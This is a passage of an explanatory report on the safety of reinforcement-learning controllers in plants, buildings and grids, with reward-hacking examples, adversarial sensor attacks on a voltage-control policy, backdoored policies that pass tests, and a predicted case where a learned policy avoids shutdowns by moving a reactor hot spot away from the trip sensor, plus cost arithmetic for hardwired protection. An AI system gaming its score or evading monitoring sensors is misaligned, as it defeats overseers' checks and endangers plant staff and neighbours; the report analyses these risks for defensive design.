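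Before using a policy, an owner can also have engineers test a frozen copy in thousands of simulated emergencies, or even prove some of its properties, as *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does for one heating policy. But rare failures take many tests to find. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* evaluated its agents from 50 starting conditions. If a policy passed 50 random runs without breaking a limit, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, all in a simulator that may differ from the plant.

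Test results also become outdated if the controller keeps learning. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a policy trained on a model can perform poorly where the real process differs, and proposes to keep training it on plant data. This may well improve control, but the plant would then be running a policy that nobody had tested in its current form.

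### Four causes of a dangerous command

A policy can send a dangerous command for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

| Cause | Would testing before use reveal it? | Remedy, besides physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified objective | Often, if engineers measure the hazard as well as the score | Change the score |
| Conditions outside training | Only if the tests include those conditions | Switch to a conventional controller when readings leave the training range |
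| Manipulated inputs or training data | Seldom, because false readings may start later and altered data may leave no visible sign | Independent sensors, checks on the data |
| Replaced model | No, if someone replaces it after the tests | Control over updates, comparison with the tested file |

### Badly specified objectives

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In one, the score is flawed. In the other, the score may be reasonable, but the software exploits a bug or omission in the training environment.

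*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) demonstrates a flawed score in a toy world with pits. When falling into a pit earned a reward of +20, the best policy was to end the episode in the nearest pit, and the agent learned it in all ten training runs. When the reward was +5, the agent also headed for the pit because it had not trained enough, even though this was not the best policy. Engineers who saw only the behaviour could not tell these cases apart. More training would correct the +5 agent, but the +20 agent would still head for the pit.

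In a plant, the score is usually a weighted sum of several terms, and the weights determine which limits the policy stays within. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a simulated house with a heat pump. Their score penalized energy use and each degree outside the comfort range, and they tested twelve weights on comfort. At the largest weight, two learning algorithms and a conventional predictive controller differed by at most 2% in energy use. Treating comfort as a strict constraint instead of a weighted penalty changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

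In the learning algorithms, even the strict version limits only the expected total violation, not the violation at each step. It does this by raising the weight on comfort, up to a maximum of 100. An owner who is told that a policy was trained "with constraints" may therefore have one that was penalized for breaking a limit but is not prevented from doing so. That is acceptable for the temperature of a living room, but not for the pressure in a vessel.

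Cheap operation tends to push settings to their limits, as it did in Li and Zhang's office. Their policy chose the temperatures of the supply air and the heating water. Its score gave 80% of the weight to energy and carbon, and gave comfort no weight when the building was empty. On the simulated July day, the cheapest operation held both settings at their lowest values and cost $35.51. A policy trained without examples from the old schedule came within six cents of that cost.

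The lowest permitted water temperature was about 37°C. When the researchers lowered this limit to about 17°C in a preliminary run, the water setting fell below the outdoor temperature and broke a physical constraint in the simulator. The extra range was also worth almost nothing, since allowing water at 27°C had saved only three cents a day. The minimum settings made nobody uncomfortable on the one mild day tested, but they would not heat the building in a cold winter.

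### Conditions outside training

Process plants are hard to simulate realistically, and *HOFLON* (2025) describes training on records of past operation instead. These records contain few examples of what to do near an accident, because a well-run plant is almost never close to one.

The best evidence on how control policies perform when moved from simulation to real equipment comes from buildings, but it is limited. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the studies had used a real building. It also describes a policy that, in simulation, matched an ideal predictive controller on temperature but used 29% more energy. Over two months in a real building, the same policy controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Unfamiliar conditions therefore do not always cause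 problems, but two months in one cooling season include few emergencies.

If a hundred sites run the same policy, a heatwave outside its training range could cause the same mistake at all of them at once, whereas a hundred human operators would probably respond in different ways. In Phase 1 terms, the policy is widely deployed technology, like a single brand of controller used in all of a utility's substations.

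### Manipulated readings and data

Even a well-trained policy acts on whatever readings it receives. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a policy to manage voltages on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid, then altered its voltage readings by up to 10% of normal voltage. They assumed the attacker knew the policy completely. The table shows how often a voltage left the permitted band of ±5% during 1,200 hourly steps.

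| Readings during training | Readings during the test | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 650 |
| Accurate | Altered by a simple method | 3,000 |
| Accurate | Altered by a stronger method | 5,437 |
| Altered by the simple method | Altered by the simple method | 0 |
| Altered by the simple method | Altered by the stronger method | 257 |
| Altered by the stronger method | Altered by either method | 0 |

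Training on false readings clearly helped, and it slightly improved the score on accurate readings. But the 257 violations show that the protection may not extend to a stronger attack than the one used in training. An operator who monitored only the score would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. The simple method lowered the score from −7.1 to −23.3, further than the stronger method did (−20.0), but caused far fewer violations.

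Testing with random faults can also give false reassurance. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reports tests of a policy that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid. With random sensor faults, the policy's total reward and the time before the grid failed mostly stayed above 90% of normal. Both measures fell below 30% when the researchers trained a second program to choose when and how to disturb the readings.

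The learned disturbance changed 53 of every 1,000 actions, while the heaviest random faults changed 34, so most of the difference in effect must come from which actions changed and when. The experiment supports treating attacks as deliberate rather than random, as CCE does. But it may overstate the danger in a control room, because the policy is meant to advise a human dispatcher, who could reject a strange recommendation.

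*From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes learned control of heating valves in buildings, proves a bound on how far any single corrupt reading can influence its forecasts. This is useful against a broken sensor, but an attacker who can alter one reading may be able to alter many, which the bound does not cover.

### Replaced models

An attacker could also tamper with the policy by altering its training data or replacing its file. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) explains that a policy with a hidden backdoor behaves like a clean one unless a particular trigger appears. Such a policy could therefore pass ordinary tests.

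With a tampered policy, some of Phase 3's warning signs return. The attacker probably needed information about the plant and access to the training system, and obtaining either can leave traces. Plant staff can also compare the installed file with the one they tested, but this will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the tested file. In that case, physical limits on the policy's outputs may be the only thing that prevents damage once the backdoor is triggered.

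### Avoiding the trip instead of the hazard

Shutdowns are expensive, so engineers are likely to penalize them in the controller's score. The penalty can cause problems when the trip measures only part of the hazard.

In a reactor with a catalyst bed that heats up, a temperature trip might have one sensor near the outlet. A policy could avoid trips by keeping the whole bed cooler, but this reduces production. It could also avoid them without reducing production, by changing the flow so that the hottest spot forms far from the sensor. A score that counts production and trips favours the hidden hot spot. This kind of training can defeat a hardwired trip without changing it, because the training acts directly on the commands. This is a prediction from how reinforcement learning works, and none of the building and grid experiments above tested it.

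Dropping the penalty creates a different problem. In Li and Zhang's simulator, the score for each step lies between −1 and 0. Suppose a plant used a similar score, the policy typically got −0.4 a step, and a trip ended the training run. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing to run would be worth about −40 in total. Tripping would then be the better choice even with a penalty of 10, much like the pit in the toy world.

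A better approach is to score the hazard directly. A simulator can calculate the temperature everywhere in the bed, even if the real reactor has only one sensor, so engineers can penalise the hottest point during training. They can also continue each run through the shutdown and restart instead of ending it at the trip. On the real plant, a few extra thermometers left out of the score would show whether the heat had moved.

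### More demands on the relief valve

A policy that earns more near a limit will tend to operate there. Suppose the vessel's highest pressure each day follows a bell curve centered on the setpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.37 bar. Without intervention from the alarm or the shutdown system, the pressure would reach 10 bar about once a century at a setpoint of 8.5 bar, and about once a year at 8.97 bar.

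Good control can offset this. If the policy halved the fluctuations, it could run at 9.25 bar with no more demands than before. But the safety of that setpoint would depend on the policy continuing to perform well. If an unfamiliar disturbance brought the old fluctuations back, demands on the relief valve would rise to about eight a year.

The usual hazard estimate, demand rate times PFDavg, does not hold at such rates. Mitchell and colleagues class a relief valve as low-demand only if it is inspected at least twice as often as demands occur. With Savannah River's average test interval of 3.88 years, that is at most one demand about every eight years.

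A more general formula follows from asking what happens after a valve fails. Dangerous failures occur at a rate λ. If one occurs t years after a test, the valve stays out of action for the remaining T − t years. With demands at a rate D, the chance that at least one arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−D(T−t)). Averaging over the interval gives:

hazard rate = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)]

For a valve with a PFDavg of 0.01, λ is 2 × 0.01 ÷ 3.88, or about 0.0052 a year.

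| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFDavg | Hazard rate from the formula | One hazardous event in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0039 | 260 years |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 200 years |

Increasing the demand rate from one a century to one a year raises the hazard rate from about 0.0001 to 0.004 a year, or roughly 39 times. This is smaller than the hundredfold increase in demands because the hazard rate can never exceed λ. At one demand a year, most failures are followed by a demand before the next test finds them. Across 100 such vessels, hazardous events would go from one a century to one every two and a half years.

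The plant could compensate by testing more often, but the expression in brackets depends only on D × T, so a hundred times as many demands would require a test every two weeks. For most plants, reducing the number of demands would be far more practical.

The calculation assumes that failures and demands occur randomly, at constant rates and independently of each other. It also assumes that every test is perfect, that technicians repair a failed valve at once, and that any demand on a failed valve causes a hazardous event. The Savannah River data showed that some valves are stuck from the start. If such valves accounted for the entire PFDavg of 0.01, the hazard at one demand a year would be about 0.0025, so the conclusion would hardly change.

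The assumption of independence is the most doubtful. Frequent lifting can make a relief valve leak, and staff at the plant with the solidifying slurry disabled their leaking valves. A policy that causes more demands could therefore make the valve less likely to work. A policy that follows an attacker's instructions would also not produce demands at random.

### Design rules for a plant with a learned controller

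Operators should count every trip as a warning about the policy, even if the protection worked perfectly. If a relief valve is expected to lift once a century, the chance of a lift in any given year is only 1%, so a single lift is a good reason to suspend the policy and investigate. For a shutdown system that normally acts once a year, four or more trips in a year would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The count should come from a mechanical counter or a separate recorder, and a person should reset the trip. A policy that causes few trips is not necessarily safe, because it may have learned to avoid the sensor, so operators also need readings that the score does not use.

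Engineers should fix the range of each actuator physically, but many appear to be removing explicit limits instead. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared 31 conventional controller models with 31 that used AI. Blocks that enforce limits, such as a cap on a motor's current, had largely disappeared from the AI versions, although the practitioners surveyed expected to find them. Designers had left the limits to training, where they are hard to inspect. The models came from open-source collections and benchmarks, so industrial designs may be better.

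On the pressure vessel, a mechanical stop could limit how far the inlet valve opens, so that the relief valve can discharge all the inflow. A policy may hold an actuator at the end of its range for long periods, as in Li and Zhang's office, so the plant has to be safe at both ends indefinitely, in winter and summer. If no single range is safe year-round, a technician can move the stop when the season changes, but the policy should not be able to.

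The policy must also be unable to change the trip hardware, the trip setting, the range of any smart transmitter or the relief valve's test schedule. Lampe and Gold advise engineers to make a data element read-only if nothing needs to write to it. That is a sensible minimum, but an intruder who has taken over the controller can undo a software permission. The trip should therefore have its own sensor and its own wiring to the valve, with no connection through which the policy, or the account that updates it, could send a command.

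## What hardwired protection costs a plant run by AI

A trip with its own sensor and wiring costs money every year, even if the learned controller never sends a dangerous command. Owners will compare that cost with what the controller earns. Most published savings figures come from companies that sell or operate these controllers, and few are in dollars.

### What AI control has earned

One well-known early case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. They first tested a reinforcement-learning controller for six months by entering its suggestions by hand, and in January 2022 it took over both valves. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the controller, reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control over about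 a year. The 40% applies only to the steam used to keep the liquid level steady, so the saving for the whole plant would be smaller.

The controller has now run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. Fixed rules limit its commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. An ENEOS manager said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Neither account says whether any of those interlocks work without software.

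Google's data centres are another example. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI that sent new cooling commands every five minutes, which the local control system checked before carrying out. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the controller may have relied on prediction instead. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a later reinforcement-learning system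 that saved 14 to 21% in a working data centre.

Some newer systems also control equipment directly. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents run the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that they initially cut the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) by 10 to 15% and electricity by about 5%, but gives no baseline period. The agents work through the plant's ordinary control system so that its existing safety functions still apply. At a refinery in Kawasaki, an AI has adjusted 13 valves on a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes the AI's operation as more stable and efficient than manual operation, but gives no figures.

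Other systems change only setpoints. Imubit, a US company, says it has deployed more than 100 controllers, which send setpoints to a plant's existing controls within limits the plant's engineers choose. Imubit's *Customers and results* puts the gain at $2 million to $4 million a year for each hydrocracker, a refinery unit that uses hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter fuels. In one case the gain was about $0.40 a barrel. BCG's *The AI-First Refiner* (2026) estimates $0.10 to $0.50 a barrel from AI in refinery operations generally. Imubit's figure falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because BCG, a consultancy, also sells AI services.

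At the German chemical company Evonik, an AI recommends operating points for a unit that purifies 1-butene, and operators decide whether to use them. Steam use per tonne fell by about 6% in the first applications. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live trial at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi in which the software can also make automated decisions. The companies so far claim only "potential" gains in efficiency. The hotel valve controller in *From Data to Valves* calculates commands for 104 units but does not carry them out, and its developers say they have not yet established any savings.

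In the power industry, *Research and Application of Intelligent Combustion Optimization Control Technology* (Liu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-loop control of combustion in a coal-fired boiler, but the largest savings come from planning software. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from better choices of which generators to run, and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts. A hardwired turbine trip would hardly affect either, since neither depends on running the turbine closer to its limits.

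The most independent measurement is also one of the smallest. *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) reports a trial that GSA, the US government's property agency, ran with a national laboratory at a courthouse in Las Vegas. The software changed setpoints for air temperature and pressure, and the building used 4.3% less energy than in 2021. At an assumed 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth about $9,000 a year. The building was already efficient, so there was less to save. The software also set the duct pressure too low for a time, comfort complaints increased, and the building's staff eventually asked GSA to switch it off.

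### The yearly bill for a fixed device

To compare the costs, suppose a hydrocracker processes 20,000 barrels a day at a profit of $10 a barrel, or $200,000 a day, and AI control adds $3 million a year, in the middle of Imubit's range. As in Marszal's hydrogen reactor, the main danger is a reaction that heats itself until the vessel or its pipes fail. A programmable system already shuts the unit down at high temperature, and the owner is considering an analog copy of that shutdown. The amounts below are assumptions unless a source is named.

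*Purchase and engineering.* Sensors and relays usually cost much less than the work of designing, installing and documenting them in a running refinery. If the whole job costs $500,000, that is $51,000 a year over 20 years at 8% interest. An owner would need quotations, because the price depends heavily on whether the vessel has spare sensor fittings and whether workers can install the wiring during a planned shutdown.

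Each site needs its own design, and Lampe and Gold warn that every added control loop makes the analysis more complex. They advise engineers to concentrate on the loops that matter most to the plant's purpose and to check which loops affect one another. Engineers can reuse some of the work done for an AI project. ENEOS and Yokogawa built a simulator of their column before training the controller, and Evonik simulated more than a million operating conditions. Engineers could use such a simulator to decide where a trip should act, if they also check the result against plant data.

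Testing a simple device can be very cheap. The savings that Mitchell and colleagues calculated for Savannah River's relief valves imply a cost of roughly $3,000 per inspection, or less than $800 a year per valve. Stopping production for a test costs much more. An extra day of downtime at the hydrocracker would cost $200,000, so the owner would want to test the trip during planned shutdowns.

If those come only every four years, the trip is less reliable, but this matters surprisingly little against an attack. With a dangerous failure rate of 0.01 a year, PFDavg is 0.005 with yearly tests and 0.02 with a test every four years. The trip would stop 98% of attacks instead of 99.5%. Even if an attack that would otherwise cost $100 million came once in 1,000 years, the difference would be worth only $1,500 a year. The owner can therefore wait for the planned shutdown and budget $20,000 a year for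 tests and maintenance. (Mechanical overspeed trips are an exception, because testing them can itself be dangerous.)

Suppose a false trip, or unnecessary shutdown, stops the hydrocracker for three days and costs $600,000. If a single analog channel causes one false trip every 20 years, the average cost is $30,000 a year. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) also points out that emergency shutdowns expose equipment to risk while conditions are changing quickly.

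Three channels with two-out-of-three voting nearly eliminate this cost. If each channel raises false alarms at a rate s and technicians repair it within a time r, the rate at which two overlap is:

false trip rate ≈ 6 × s² × r

With s at 0.05 a year and repairs within three days, that is about one false trip in 8,000 years. Shared causes would produce more, about one in 400 years if one false alarm in twenty affects all three channels. The final relay, which the channels share, might add one per century. In total, false trips would cost about $8,000 a year. Repairs can be this quick only if someone notices the faulty channel, so each channel should have a warning lamp.

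*Remote adjustment and diagnostics.* An owner who replaces a digital trip with an analog one loses the accurate threshold and automatic fault detection that EPRI values. Keeping the digital trip and adding an analog copy avoids this loss, and comparing the two temperature readings may also reveal a drifting sensor.

The loss is greater when a fixed device replaces something the AI needs to adjust. If ENEOS had fitted its column with two self-acting regulators, the AI would have had no valves left to control, and the steam saving would probably have disappeared. When the gain comes from remote adjustment, putting fixed limits around an adjustable valve loses much less of that gain than replacing the valve with a fixed one.

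| Cost of the analog shutdown | Dollars a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design, purchase and installation | 51,000 | Assumed price, spread over 20 years |
| Tests and maintenance | 20,000 | Assumed, with tests during planned shutdowns |
| False trips | 8,000 | Assumed failure rates and a $600,000 loss per trip |
| Total before any lost operating margin | 79,000 | 2.6% of the AI's assumed gain |

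### When a fixed limit costs nothing

Operating margin could easily be the largest cost, but it is often zero, because a limit reduces profit only if the plant would otherwise operate beyond it. Imubit explains that raising a hydrocracker's temperature produces more valuable fuel up to an economic optimum, beyond which too much of the fuel breaks down into cheaper products such as gas. If the trip is set well above that optimum, a profit-maximizing controller gains no profit by approaching it.

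Several of the reported savings also have little to do with safety limits. ENEOS saved steam by using more waste heat. Evonik's operators had been running the unit with a wide margin to guarantee product quality, and the AI helped them reduce that margin. A hardwired temperature or pressure trip probably wouldn't have reduced either company's savings.

A new device may also require no extra operating margin because an existing one already sets a tighter limit. On the pressure vessel from earlier sections, the programmable shutdown acts at 9.5 bar and the hardwired interlock at 9.7, so removing the interlock would not let the AI run at a higher pressure. The hydrocracker's owner could set the analog copy to act slightly above the programmable shutdown, provided the vessel is still safe at that setting.

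Conventional controllers also give up production near a trip. Alhazmi tested an AI supervisor on a simulated chemical plant that shuts down when reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals (30 bar). The plant's standard control strategy includes loops that cut production as the pressure approaches that limit. The AI could change setpoints but not valves. A software check rejected most proposals that would bring the pressure within 25 kilopascals of the trip and closer to it than doing nothing would. That margin is less than 1% of the limit.

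A fixed device needs a wider margin if it is imprecise, like a mechanical overspeed trip that can drift by 50 rpm. It also costs more if the safe limit changes with conditions, because it has to be set to the strictest value all year. If the AI earns its $3 million by raising the hydrocracker's temperature by 10°C to the optimum, for example, a fixed limit that stops it short would lose part of that gain, and how much depends on the shape of the profit curve.

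| Highest temperature the limit allows | Loss if profit levels off at the optimum | Loss if profit rises steadily up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| At the optimum or above | $0 | $0 |
| 1°C below | $30,000 a year | $300,000 a year |
| 3°C below | $270,000 a year | $900,000 a year |

In the middle column, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so a plant running slightly short of it loses very little. A hydrocracker should behave roughly like this. The last column fits a plant that could sell everything it makes and must cut output because of the limit. Its owner has a strong reason to look for a better device, such as a more accurate sensor or a stronger vessel.

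Imubit adds that the optimum changes with the feed, the age of the catalyst and prices. A limit that does not restrict the plant in March may therefore do so in October, so engineers should check it against a full year of operation. Google planned to widen its AI's operating range as the technology matured. With hardwired limits, each change would require a technician and a new safety review. This would delay some savings but prevent anyone from widening the range without review.

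### The attack rate at which the device pays

Relief valve engineers already make this kind of comparison. Harris and Gross (2010), in *Adjusting Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Intervals Using Statistical Modeling*, weigh the expected loss from a stuck valve against the lifetime cost of testing. For the analog shutdown, the calculation can run backwards to find the attack rate at which the device covers its cost:

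break-even rate = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of attacks stopped)

Suppose a ruptured hydrocracker costs its owner $100 million, less than EPRI's estimate for a large turbine, and the analog shutdown stops 98% of attacks that would otherwise destroy the unit.

| Effect of the fixed limit on the AI | Total cost a year | The device pays if such attacks come more often than once in about |
|---|---|---|
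| None | $79,000 | 1,200 years |
| 1°C below the optimum, profit levels off | $109,000 | 900 years |
| 3°C below the optimum, profit levels off | $349,000 | 280 years |
| 3°C below the optimum, profit rises steadily | $979,000 | 100 years |

The AI's gain affects these results only through the lost margin. A more profitable controller makes the device easier to afford, but it does not make an attack more likely or more expensive.

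Nobody can say with confidence whether a real plant would suffer a destructive attack more or less often than once in 1,200 years. If there are 10,000 comparable plants in the world, and the Triton attack counts as the only such event in ten years although it destroyed nothing, the rate is one per 100,000 plant-years and the device looks like a poor investment. But attackers do not choose plants at random. If only 100 of those plants were attractive targets, the rate for them would be one per 1,000 plant-years, and the device would pay for itself.

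Even that second figure is very uncertain. With one event in 1,000 plant-years, a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 180 years to one in 40,000. The estimate also depends on attackers being no more capable or numerous in the next ten years than in the last ten. An owner could defend almost any answer by choosing which plants to count.

Ordinary failures are easier to estimate than attacks, and sometimes they are enough to justify the device. Suppose the sensors and logic of the programmable shutdown fail on 0.5% of demands. If dangerous temperatures occur once in 50 years, those failures would destroy the unit about once in 10,000 years, which is too rare to justify the cost of an analog copy. If a learned controller operates closer to the limit and dangerous temperatures occur once in five years, they would destroy the unit about once in 1,000 years. The copy would then pay for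 itself, as long as it does not restrict the AI.

AI control could also reduce the number of demands. In Alhazmi's simulations, the AI supervisors stabilised almost every disturbance that caused a shutdown under basic controls. However, their forecasts started from the plant's exact state and included future disturbances, information that no real plant would have. An owner should therefore count demands before and after installing the AI rather than assume the rate will rise or fall.

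### Whether to average over a catastrophe

Engineers disagree about whether this kind of arithmetic suits sabotage. CCE leaves likelihood out when it ranks events, and Wright and colleagues argue that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Treating the attack rate as fixed is also a problem, because a skilled attacker who learns that one refinery has an analog shutdown may choose another without one. The first refinery's owner then gains more than the calculation suggests, but the danger to the industry as a whole may hardly change.

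An average also doesn't show whether losses come one at a time or all at once. If a company owns 100 identical units and each faces one destructive attack in 1,000 years, it should expect to lose one unit every ten years. Accidents might happen one at a time like that, and a large company could survive them. But one piece of malicious code could destroy all 100 units on the same day, once in 1,000 years. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second costs $10 billion at once and could bankrupt the company. Such a company might sensibly pay more for protection than its expected loss, as people do when they insure their houses.

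Supporters of expected-loss reasoning reply that money is limited. A plant may have 50 scenarios that could destroy equipment, and treating them all as intolerable doesn't help decide which to fix first. Regulators accept some reasoning of this kind even for nuclear plants, where an applicant may show that a common-cause failure contributes little to risk. Without any estimate, a company might spend $979,000 a year on one shutdown when the same money could have paid for a dozen cheaper ones elsewhere.

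The break-even rate is most useful for sorting devices, because it doesn't require an estimate of the attack rate. If a float switch would pay for itself even with one attack in 50,000 years, an owner can install it without further debate. If a device would pay for itself only with an attack every ten years, engineers should look for a cheaper design. For devices in between, like the hydrocracker's analog shutdown, the main danger is a false sense of precision, so it makes more sense to ask whether the organisation and the people living nearby could recover from the event.

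### Who pays for losses outside the fence

The $100 million in the example covers only the owner's loss. If the hydrocracker's failure also released a toxic gas that caused $1 billion of harm to neighbours, the device would be worth its cost to society at any attack rate above about once in 13,600 years. An owner who counted only its own loss would still use a threshold of once in 1,200 years. Between those two rates, the device is worth its cost to society, but the owner has no financial reason to install it.

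Courts can make a company compensate its neighbours, which narrows this gap. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, which for a small manufacturer may be far less than the damage it could cause. A calculation in dollars also has limits, because compensation could not restore the thousands of lives lost at Bhopal. People near the plant carry most of that risk and receive none of the $3 million a year that the AI earns.

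Insurance can widen the gap. If the hydrocracker's policy covered everything above the first $10 million, hardwired protection would save the owner money only if attacks came more often than about once every 124 years. An insurer can correct this by charging less for plants with hardwired protection or by requiring it, as some insurers already do for overspeed trips. That works only if the policy covers cyberattacks. If it excludes them, the owner bears the full on-site loss, and the neighbours are no better protected.

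Regulators can require a non-programmable safeguard wherever an attack could kill people off site. This rule would be simple to state, but it would cover plants where the device costs far more than usual, so owners would need a way to propose an equally safe alternative. Public funders can instead pay part of the cost, an approach that Idaho's grants for drinking-water systems encourage. This especially suits small water utilities, because their customers would suffer the harm from an attack and also pay for the protection through their bills.
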